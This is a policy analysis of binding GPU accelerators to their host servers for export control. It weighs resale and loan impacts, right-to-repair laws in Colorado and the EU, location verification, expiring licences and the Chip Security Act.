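In July 2026, the procurement company Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), demand comes from AI startups, cloud providers and other businesses that want more computing without paying for the newest chips. Dell, HPE and Supermicro also sell refurbished GPU servers with a warranty, typically for 30–40% less than new ones, according to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*. Much of the supply comes from large cloud companies replacing old equipment.

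Sellers offer both loose chips and complete servers. Exit Technologies, which buys used hardware, warns owners in *What Your H100, HGX, and DGX Fleet Is Worth* not to price an eight-GPU server like loose PCIe cards. Loose cards and loose SXM modules also have different buyers, because they fit different servers. There is little public data on how many chips are sold loose and how many are sold in complete servers.

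Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 each in mid-2024, when new ones were scarce, and that prices then dropped sharply. Renting an H100 cost about $2.10 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak of more than $8. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cited this drop to argue that old chips would lose their value quickly. Nvidia releases a better chip roughly every year, and an old one is useful only to buyers with enough power and cooling, many of whom are trying to sell old chips themselves.

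But the market recovered in 2026. Customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Barkr, which values GPUs as loan collateral, publishes an index that tracks each model's resale price over time. The index reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, compared with 100 in July 2024.

None of these figures is very reliable. Barkr combines its own sales data with public listings, which show asking prices, not sale prices. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its price data does not come from observed sales and can't support conclusions about the whole market. Still, a three-year-old accelerator is clearly worth thousands of dollars, and its owner would lose that resale value if a lock made it unsellable.

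### What a bound chip would sell for

As an illustration, take a new eight-GPU H100 server, which costs about $190,000, and suppose a used one sells for $125,000, roughly a third less. Suppose also that loose modules sell for $12,000 each, that re-pairing a chip costs its new owner $300 in fees and delay, and that a chip nobody can re-pair is worth $300 as scrap.

| What is for sale | No binding | Binding, with re-pairing | Binding, without re-pairing |
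|---|---|---|---|
| One loose chip | $12,000 | $11,700 | $300 |
| Eight chips from a server with a dead baseboard | $96,000 | $93,600 | $2,400 |
| A complete working server | $125,000 | About $124,400 | About $109,000 |

The complete server keeps most of its value in every case because the chips stay in their original host. Without re-pairing, it loses some value because the buyer can't replace chips that fail later. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the server would provide about 13% less computing over three years than if all eight chips kept working, and the table takes the full 13% off the price. With re-pairing, the buyer would expect to replace about two chips in that time, at an extra cost of $600.

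An honest seller of a loose chip therefore loses very little under transferable pairing, but almost all of the chip's value under permanent pairing. But the $300 cost is a guess, and buyers would offer much less than $11,700 if approval took three months or they thought the authority might refuse.

A buyer who cannot get approval, such as a smuggler, should pay only the scrap price for a loose chip. But someone who bought 1,000 locked chips at $300 each and got them approved by fraud would make about $11.4 million, which is enough to bribe an official. The authority should therefore be particularly careful with chips sold for scrap.

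Refurbishers would need chips re-paired in bulk. Suppose one buys 100 servers, each with seven working chips and one dead one. It could take apart 13 servers for their 91 working chips and use 87 of those to complete the other 87 servers, which would require 87 new pairing records. Without re-pairing, the refurbisher could sell only 100 incomplete servers.

Buyers of used AMD processors often could not tell whether a processor was locked. Accelerator sellers could avoid this problem by having the chip sign a random number from the buyer before the sale, which would prove the chip's identity. The authority could then confirm that it would approve the chip for one of the buyer's hosts. The authority would need to know who owned each chip, so every sale of a loose chip would leave a record. Some owners would dislike that, but it would help the authority spot stolen chips.

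### Loans secured on GPUs

Many AI companies borrow money to buy GPUs, with the GPUs as collateral. TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs used as collateral for loans* puts such loans at more than $20 billion, including $10 billion for the British startup Fluidstack. In one common arrangement, a separate company buys the GPUs and leases them to the AI company. If the AI company stops paying, the owner can sell the GPUs or use them elsewhere, according to Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*.

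If each chip is bound to its server, a lender can still seize and sell complete servers. Binding to a whole cluster would be worse for the lender, who would need a new record for every machine sold separately. Binding to a class of hosts would also be a problem for the lender if the class consisted of the borrower's own servers and the bankrupt borrower held the class key.

Lenders would probably want the authority to commit in writing to approving any lawful buyer after a default. They might also want it to record their claim on each chip and refuse to re-pair the chip for a new owner without their consent, which would protect them if a failing borrower quietly sold the modules out of its servers. Routine repairs would need an exception, since a lender would not want to approve 25 chip replacements a day.

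Resale value may matter less to lenders than the customer contracts behind a loan. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* compares two loans to the cloud company CoreWeave. One, backed by a contract with a very large cloud customer, had an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark. The other, backed by three-year contracts, was 5.5 points above it, although the chips were the same. Wing concludes that lenders set rates mostly by the customer's ability to pay and the length of the contract. The rating agency KBRA, in *AI Credit*, also considers cash flow more important than the hardware alone.

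Suppose a $100 million loan has a 2% chance of default each year, and binding reduces what the lender would recover by $10 million. The expected loss rises by $200,000 a year, which the lender could cover by charging 0.2 percentage points more interest. That is much smaller than the 3.25-point gap between the two CoreWeave loans. Lenders might charge more at first because they would have no experience of selling bound chips. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* notes that lenders already lack a good reference for GPUs' future value.

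Export law already limits who can use or buy the chips. 9fin reports that a proposed $4 billion GPU loan for a data center in Indonesia was more complicated because some of its users were Chinese companies that face legal restrictions on buying certain chips. Even without binding, a lender there could not lawfully sell seized chips to every buyer, so binding would add a technical barrier to sales that are already illegal.

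### Colorado's ban on parts pairing

Colorado has the American repair law most likely to affect binding. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, counts it as parts pairing whenever a manufacturer's software recognises a component by an identifier that no other component shares. For equipment manufactured for the first time and sold or used in the state after that date, a manufacturer may not use parts pairing to:

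- prevent or inhibit an owner or independent repairer from installing or enabling a working replacement part, even one that the manufacturer has not approved;
- reduce the equipment's functionality or performance; or
- display misleading warnings about unidentified parts.

Manufacturers may still use pairing to record and display a device's repair history. They may also pair standalone biometric sensors, unless these come bundled with a commonly replaced part such as a screen.

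Unless a product is exempt, Colorado's right-to-repair law covers any hardware that depends on digital electronics, whether the buyer is a person or a company. The many exemptions include motor vehicles, medical devices, industrial equipment, aircraft, video game consoles and some internet routers, but not servers or data centers. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* confirms that the law covers data-center equipment, and the industry groups that later tried to change the law read it the same way.

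A manufacturer must also give independent repairers the parts, tools and documentation it provides for repairs, on terms as good as those its authorised repairers get. Software tools must be free. So if Nvidia's contractors could get a pairing record within an hour, an independent shop could argue that it should get one as quickly and without a fee.

### Would binding break Colorado's law?

Binding closely fits the definition of parts pairing, because the accelerator's firmware would identify its host by a unique key. Preventing a working chip from starting in a new server would probably break the first rule, and making it run slowly there would probably break the second.

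The law forbids inhibiting a repair as well as preventing it, so it might not be enough for a manufacturer to show that anyone eligible can get a chip paired again. That defense might help if approval were automatic, as it mostly is for iPhone parts, but an authority that never refused or delayed anyone would do little for export control.

The definition of parts pairing refers to software, while the part of the law about repair materials lists firmware separately from embedded software. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a check in firmware, or in fixed circuits like those in Petrie's off-switch, is not parts pairing. If the regulator controls the authority's key, the manufacturer might also argue that the regulator is the one blocking the repair. Neither argument is very convincing, since the manufacturer would still have built the lock.

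The starting date is also unclear. "Manufactured for the first time" could refer to when each chip was made or when its model was first made. A new H100 would be exempt under the second reading because Nvidia launched the model in 2022. The difference would matter if a firmware update added binding to existing models, but a new model designed with binding would be covered either way.

The law does not require manufacturers to supply tools that override anti-theft measures "that the owner has set". This exception might therefore be more likely to apply when a cloud company chooses to bind its chips to deter theft than when a manufacturer binds every chip it sells. But optional binding would not stop an owner who wants to divert chips, because that owner would leave it off.

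Pairing that only recorded a chip's new host would be lawful, because the law lets manufacturers keep repair histories. But a smuggler could ignore the record.

No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The first suits under the law came in 2026, when Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued three manufacturers. According to Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026), Acme accuses the payment-terminal maker Toast and the camera makers Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design of making parts, tools and manuals hard to get. Those cases could show how strictly judges apply the law, but they are about withheld repair materials rather than locked parts.

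The possible penalties are modest for a company of Nvidia's size. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) lists the remedies as repair, reimbursement of repair costs and damages from private suits, with no fixed civil penalty. Damages could still be large if a cloud company could not use thousands of its chips.

### The attempt to exempt critical infrastructure

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) might have settled the question. It would have exempted information technology "intended to be used in critical infrastructure" from the state's repair law. The bill used a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that their failure would severely harm national security, the economy or public health.

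The state's attorney general could have reviewed whether equipment qualified, partly by checking whether the manufacturer sold it under business or government contracts rather than in shops. Equipment would have been exempt during the review. AI servers would easily have met the contract criterion, but it is less clear that every AI data center is vital to the country.

Cisco and IBM supported the bill. Joseph Lee of Cisco told senators that a home router is fundamentally different from the equipment that manages a power grid, according to 404 Media's *Data Center Tech Lobbyists Fearmonger*. Both companies argued that repair rights might suit consumer products but could endanger critical infrastructure, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026). Anthony Hartsook, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that foreign adversaries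 could use repair information to reverse-engineer equipment and find ways to break in.

Repair groups thought the exemption was far too broad. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* argued that manufacturers could claim it for almost any electronic product, and that Cisco wanted to protect its repair business. Paul Roberts, who founded the security group SecuRepairs, told senators that attacks on infrastructure had nothing to do with the information the law covers. The security researcher Billy Rios added that owners need repair tools to respond quickly to attacks on their systems.

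Binding could make it harder to repair old computers that their manufacturers no longer support. Todd Bone, a consultant on used computer equipment, described how his former company repaired such machines, including Air Force supercomputers and other government systems, some of them more than 15 years old. If those machines had contained bound accelerators, the company would have needed an authority that was still willing to approve repairs after the manufacturer had stopped supporting them.

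The Colorado Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April, but a House committee rejected it by seven votes to four on 27 April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026). The governor's office has acknowledged that the law may need further exemptions, so legislators could try again. A narrower bill that exempted only accelerators under export control would avoid the main objection of the repair groups, who asked manufacturers to name the specific equipment they were worried about.

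### Oregon, Washington and Minnesota

Other states' laws are less of an obstacle to binding. Oregon and Washington also ban parts pairing, but their laws probably do not cover most AI servers. Minnesota's law covers some data-center equipment but does not ban pairing.

| State | Are data-center accelerators covered? | Is parts pairing banned? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably | Yes | Private suits for repair, reimbursement or damages |
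| Oregon | Probably not, because the law covers consumer electronics | Yes | Attorney general, with penalties of $1,000 a day from July 2027 |
| Washington | Probably not if they count as critical infrastructure | Yes, in much the same terms as Colorado | Attorney general only |
| Minnesota | Yes, unless they count as critical infrastructure | No | Attorney general only, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

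The entries on critical infrastructure rely partly on a letter from the Consumer Technology Association, which told Colorado's legislators that theirs was the only state to include critical infrastructure equipment. The association was lobbying for the exemption, so it had a reason to make Colorado look unusual. iFixit agrees that Minnesota has an exception for critical infrastructure, but notes that the law doesn't define the term. A small company with one AI server in its office might fall outside the exception.

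Even without a ban on pairing, a manufacturer in Minnesota could face legal trouble for withholding its re-pairing tool from independent repairers. It might invoke another of the state's exceptions by arguing that releasing the tool would compromise cybersecurity. That argument would be easier to make about the authority's private key than about a website where any repairer can submit a request.

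Competition law could also limit a manufacturer that runs the authority itself. The Federal Trade Commission and several states accused the tractor maker Deere of monopolising repairs by withholding its full diagnostic software. Under a ten-year settlement reached in July 2026, Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. Nvidia could face a similar case if it approved repairs by its own contractors but refused equally qualified competitors.

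### The European repair directive

The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. It prohibits manufacturers from using contracts, hardware or software to impede repairs of the products it lists, which include servers. Two important limits may keep this rule from banning binding.

First, the directive applies to goods bought by consumers, as GZS's *Right to repair* sets out. A cloud company that buys thousands of accelerators is not a consumer. Someone who bought a single server for personal use might be, but these servers cost as much as a house, so few people buy them that way.

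The other limit is an exception for barriers justified by "legitimate and objective factors". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) gives intellectual property protection as an example but does not limit the exception to it. A manufacturer could argue that preventing illegal exports is also legitimate. That argument would be stronger if European law required the lock than if the manufacturer were enforcing American policy on a European owner. No court seems to have decided how the exception applies to export control.

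Servers must also meet EU product rules known as ecodesign requirements, whoever buys them. Right to Repair Europe's *Current State of EU Right to Repair* (2024) explains that products must meet these rules before entering the European market, and that the rules for servers have included repair requirements since 2019. Such requirements typically make products easier to take apart and keep spare parts available. A bound server could meet both of these requirements and still not work with a spare accelerator until someone approved it, so binding might comply with the wording of the rules while defeating much of their purpose.

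### If a federal law required binding

US federal law overrides state law when a company cannot obey both. If Congress required every advanced accelerator to reject unapproved hosts, Colorado could not punish Nvidia for complying. No federal law requires this yet, and the Chip Security Act would require location verification rather than binding.

Colorado's law does not require manufacturers to supply parts, tools or documentation in a way that violates federal law, and it gives owners no right to alter equipment so that it breaks federal rules. An authority could therefore refuse to re-pair a chip for a buyer barred by export law. But neither clause clearly exempts a manufacturer from the state's ban on parts pairing.

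Xerox has already raised this problem for printers. In a letter to Colorado senators, it argued that it could not comply with the ban because federal law requires anti-counterfeiting and tracing features in its machines, partly under confidential government instructions. It asked the senators to add an explicit exemption for printers to SB26-090 instead of relying on the law's existing clauses, but the bill failed. If Xerox was right to worry, an accelerator maker would also want a federal law requiring binding to explicitly override state repair rules.

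A voluntary scheme would not have this protection, even if the government encouraged it. The Bureau of Industry and Security could instead make binding a condition of export licences. State repair laws would then rarely matter, because the bound chips would be abroad and subject to local repair laws. But chips sold inside the United States would remain unbound, so a smuggler could buy those instead. The GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper passed through American warehouses.

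A federal mandate might also leave part of Colorado's law in force. If Congress required binding but did not specify who could request a new pairing record, Nvidia could obey both laws by accepting requests from independent shops on the same terms as those from its own contractors. The authority would still check that the chip, its owner and its new host were eligible. Colorado could perhaps stop Nvidia from reserving all lawful repairs for itself, though it could not force the authority to approve a barred buyer.

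## Which diversions would binding stop, and what would location checks and licences add?

Restricted chips reach barred users in four main ways. Smugglers can export new, uninstalled chips, take chips out of working servers, or ship whole servers. Barred companies can also rent chips over the internet without moving the hardware. Binding alone would stop most smuggling of chips taken from servers, and perhaps of new loose chips, but it would not stop people from shipping whole servers or renting chips remotely.

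### Which routes binding would block

A new chip has no pairing record, so under the start-up protocol it would stay locked until an authority approved its first host. If the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper were shipping loose GPUs, this would have hindered them, provided the authority refused to approve their hosts. A lock like AMD's, which takes effect only once the chip is installed in its first host, would not have stopped them.

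Binding is most useful against someone who takes chips out of their servers. It might have stopped the Blackwell chips that DeepSeek reportedly used, but only if the smugglers left the original hosts behind when they dismantled the servers.

A server moved whole would still work. If someone shipped a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen with its eight accelerators inside, the host would still have its private key and pairing record, so it would pass every check. The checks don't depend on the server's location, its owner or an internet connection. Binding would therefore not have stopped the alleged Supermicro shipments, the sham orders for servers in Thailand or the supercomputers in the Florida case.

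Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Some diversions have too few public details to tell whether binding would have stopped them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Binding would have mattered only if the chips travelled without their servers.

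Binding would not stop remote use, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be and would run normally. In his opening statement at the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US has so far responded with a legal rule rather than a technical control. BIS (2026) says its November rule on remote access brings the protections for rented computing closer to the existing controls on shipments.

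### How a ping shows where a chip is

*Location verification* means checking where a chip is, either by inspecting it or by timing its replies to servers at known places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the timing method, often called a ping. One of these servers, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond between message and reply, as with the timing check on a host.

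Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, after 5 milliseconds. That reply time shows that the chip is within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and put a copy in a computer near the landmark.

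But an honest owner with a slow connection could look suspicious. If the reply from Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds because of an indirect route, the delay would not rule out Shenzhen. The system therefore needs landmarks close to where companies keep their chips.

Location checks have had support for several years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security recommended that chip designers let owners prove that a chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have since demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s.

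### CSET's assessment of location verification

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates pings and physical inspections as the most feasible, ahead of other ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in. Pings cost less than inspections and become more attractive as the number of chips grows.

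CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with inspectors to follow up leads. Regulators would at first let companies choose their own method, and BIS could impose one after a test period. A single body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even if it changed hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers. An authority that signed pairing records would need much the same register of chips and owners, so one organisation could perhaps do both jobs.

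CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than the $1 million estimate. That estimate covered only software, and inspectors would add to the cost. CSET expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

One shortcoming of location checks is their accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay. The checks could easily distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. Nor could they show that a server had moved to another company's data center in the same city, which may also be illegal.

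A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection, citing the example of a server in Singapore that runs work for someone else. So location checks would not stop remote use either.

A location check also does not disable the chip. If a chip replies from Shenzhen or stops replying, American officials have a reason to investigate the buyer and refuse it more chips, but they cannot seize the hardware in China. A missing reply is ambiguous, because a law-abiding operator may keep its servers off the internet.

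### Nvidia's own location tool

Nvidia already has a tool for location checks called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software monitors GPUs across a customer's data centers, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States.

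The tracking tool estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or announced a lock for chips found in the wrong place. Smugglers could also avoid the requirement by using a front company that poses as another kind of business.

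US authorities sometimes track shipments rather than individual chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments at high risk of diversion, including some from Dell and Supermicro. A tracking device can reveal where a whole server is going, but smugglers who know about the tactic can search for the device.

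### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would stop a diverted chip without anyone having to find it. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving approval. He chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline, shielded from radio signals and in an unknown place.

Petrie has proposed two versions. His 2024 design puts the check in firmware and relies on security hardware that chips already have. He considers it the fastest version to deploy, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one part of the chip. His 2025 version, the off-switch made of thousands of security blocks, would require a new chip design.

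In the 2025 design, a chip loses its licence whenever the power goes off. A smuggler has to unplug a whole server to ship it, so its accelerators would need new licences before they could work in China. If the firmware instead kept licences through a power cut, the chips could run until their licences expired. If the roughly 2,250 servers that allegedly left in three weeks of the Supermicro case held eight chips each, with seven days left on their licences, they could provide as much computing as about 345 chips running for a year.

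A licence does not show where the chip is. A smuggler in Shenzhen could send the chips' random numbers to a front company in Kuala Lumpur, which would request licences as if the chips were still there. The licences would be valid because they would match those numbers. To prevent this, the authority would need to check each chip's location before renewing its licence, for example by pinging the chip.

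Licences could also give the authority some influence over remote use, because it could refuse to renew the licences of a data center that served barred customers. The authority would have to learn who the customers were from the data center's records or from investigators, since the chip cannot identify them.

Frequent renewals would burden honest operators. Under the 2025 design, every chip in a data center would need new licences after a power cut. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a network failure does not stop the chips immediately. In an emergency, someone could carry the licensing messages on a storage device.

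### What binding would add

Binding would extend a server's location check to its accelerators. Without it, a dishonest operator could remove all eight accelerators and leave the server in Kuala Lumpur, where it would keep answering pings. Bound accelerators would need that server to run, so if the server is where it should be, they are either there too or not working, unless the operator relays the server's answers to them.

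Binding would stop accelerators from running if a smuggler removed them from their server. If the smuggler shipped the whole server instead, location pings would show that it had moved or stopped responding.

Checking servers instead of chips would also mean fewer checks, which would help inspections but hardly matter for pings. If the world had 5 million governed chips and a landmark pinged each of them once a day, it would send about 58 pings a second, which an ordinary computer could handle. During an inspection, the inspector could ask each server in a data center to sign a random number, and a valid answer would mean that the accelerators bound to that server were not running elsewhere.

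The reduction is larger for licences. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each host held a single licence and answered its accelerators only while that licence was valid, a million chips in eight-chip servers would need about three licences a second. Operators of an offline data center would also have far fewer messages to carry in and out.

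A host-level licence would be less secure, because a smuggler who wanted to unlock eight accelerators would have to defeat one security chip in the host rather than thousands of circuits inside each accelerator. It would give up the main advantage of Petrie's 2025 design.

Binding becomes much less useful if every accelerator has its own location check. Nvidia's data-center GPUs already have individual keys, so each could answer pings itself. A GPU moved to Shenzhen would then reply from too far away or stop replying, whichever server it was in. Binding would not help detect the move, but it would still stop a transplanted GPU from working if the smuggler kept it offline.

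An expiring licence on every accelerator would also remove that advantage. Every chip would eventually need a new licence, whether it had been moved or was still in its original server. If a chip lost its licence at every power-off, binding would be redundant. If it kept the licence, binding would add protection only for the days until the licence expired.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a proposal that comes close to combining binding with location verification. Under this "local verification", the systems sold to one buyer keep confirming that the others are still there, so moving one unnoticed would require moving almost all of them. This resembles quorum binding, except that the systems report a missing system instead of refusing to run. The check can confirm that the systems are still together, but it doesn't show where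 they are.

The table compares the measures. It assumes that nobody breaks the locks, relays a host's answers or deceives the authority about a chip's location.

| Route | Binding alone | Location check on each chip | Binding plus location check on the host | Expiring licence on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loose chips | Stops them if they stay locked until an authority approves a host | Gives a lead | Stops them on the same condition | Stops them if the authority refuses a licence |
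| Chips taken from servers | Stops them | Gives a lead | Stops them | Stops them by the time the licence expires |
| Whole servers | No effect | Gives a lead | Gives a lead | Stops them by the time the licence expires |
| Remote use of chips that stay put | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the authority learns who the customer is |

A motion sensor in a bound server could also stop whole-server shipments, and it would not need a network connection.

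### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering location verification rather than binding. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism for exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. According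 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so would company statements and pings.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections could give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest this danger is real. She also thinks a year is too long to wait. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, defends the audit option because it suits data centers without an internet connection.

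Binding alone would probably not satisfy the bill, because a lock that stops a transplanted chip from working does not report whether anyone has moved it. The Commerce Department probably could not use the bill to require binding either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring anything that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a lock that depends on location). Binding would hinder functionality, because it stops a chip from running in an unapproved host. The group says the bill forbids kill switches, but the quoted clause only says the bill does not require them, so a manufacturer could still add binding voluntarily. No other bill in Congress appears to require binding.

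The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

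Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster also said Nvidia never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. His account is one supporter's memory of private conversations. But Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, so it evidently considers at least some form of location checking practical.

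Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This requirement sounds closer to Petrie's expiring licences than to binding.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law soon is through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers want to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the plan in July. Tim Scott first signalled support for the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiations were still under way, and Rehman expected the final text that month.

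### The objection to remote disabling

Nvidia's public position on such controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The security concern is that anyone who stole the key or found a flaw could also disable chips remotely, so a hostile state could shut down computers in hospitals or banks. The commercial concern is that foreign customers would not want to depend on hardware that Washington could switch off. CSIS also asks whether foreign buyers would trust American technology under the bill.

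The CAIS Action Fund replies that it does not want kill switches either, and that the bill would not require them. Companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. This is a good answer for location checks, because a chip can respond to a ping without containing any means of disabling it. But it does not answer the objection to expiring licences or binding, which both work by disabling chips.

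One of Petrie's design goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter calculations. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the authority's key in different places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Buyers would still have to trust whoever controlled the licences.

An outage at the authority is a much larger risk for licences than for binding, under which it would only delay repairs. If 5 million chips depended on three-day licences, an outage longer than that could stop all of them. At the $1.42 an hour that Patel and Nishball assume for an H100, the idle chips would cost about $170 million a day.

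Binding has no remote off-switch, although an authority could still gradually degrade a foreign customer's cluster by refusing repairs. An attacker might also stop chips locally by deleting their pairing records, but the operator could restore these from a backup because they are not secret.

Nobody knows how many foreign sales chipmakers would lose because of these controls. DMG Mori lost orders by insisting on relocation detectors, but its customers could switch to similar machines more easily than Nvidia's customers can switch to similar chips. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement should provide some direct evidence. If neoclouds outside the United States start choosing other suppliers to avoid it, they would probably object even more strongly to a chip that can disable itself.
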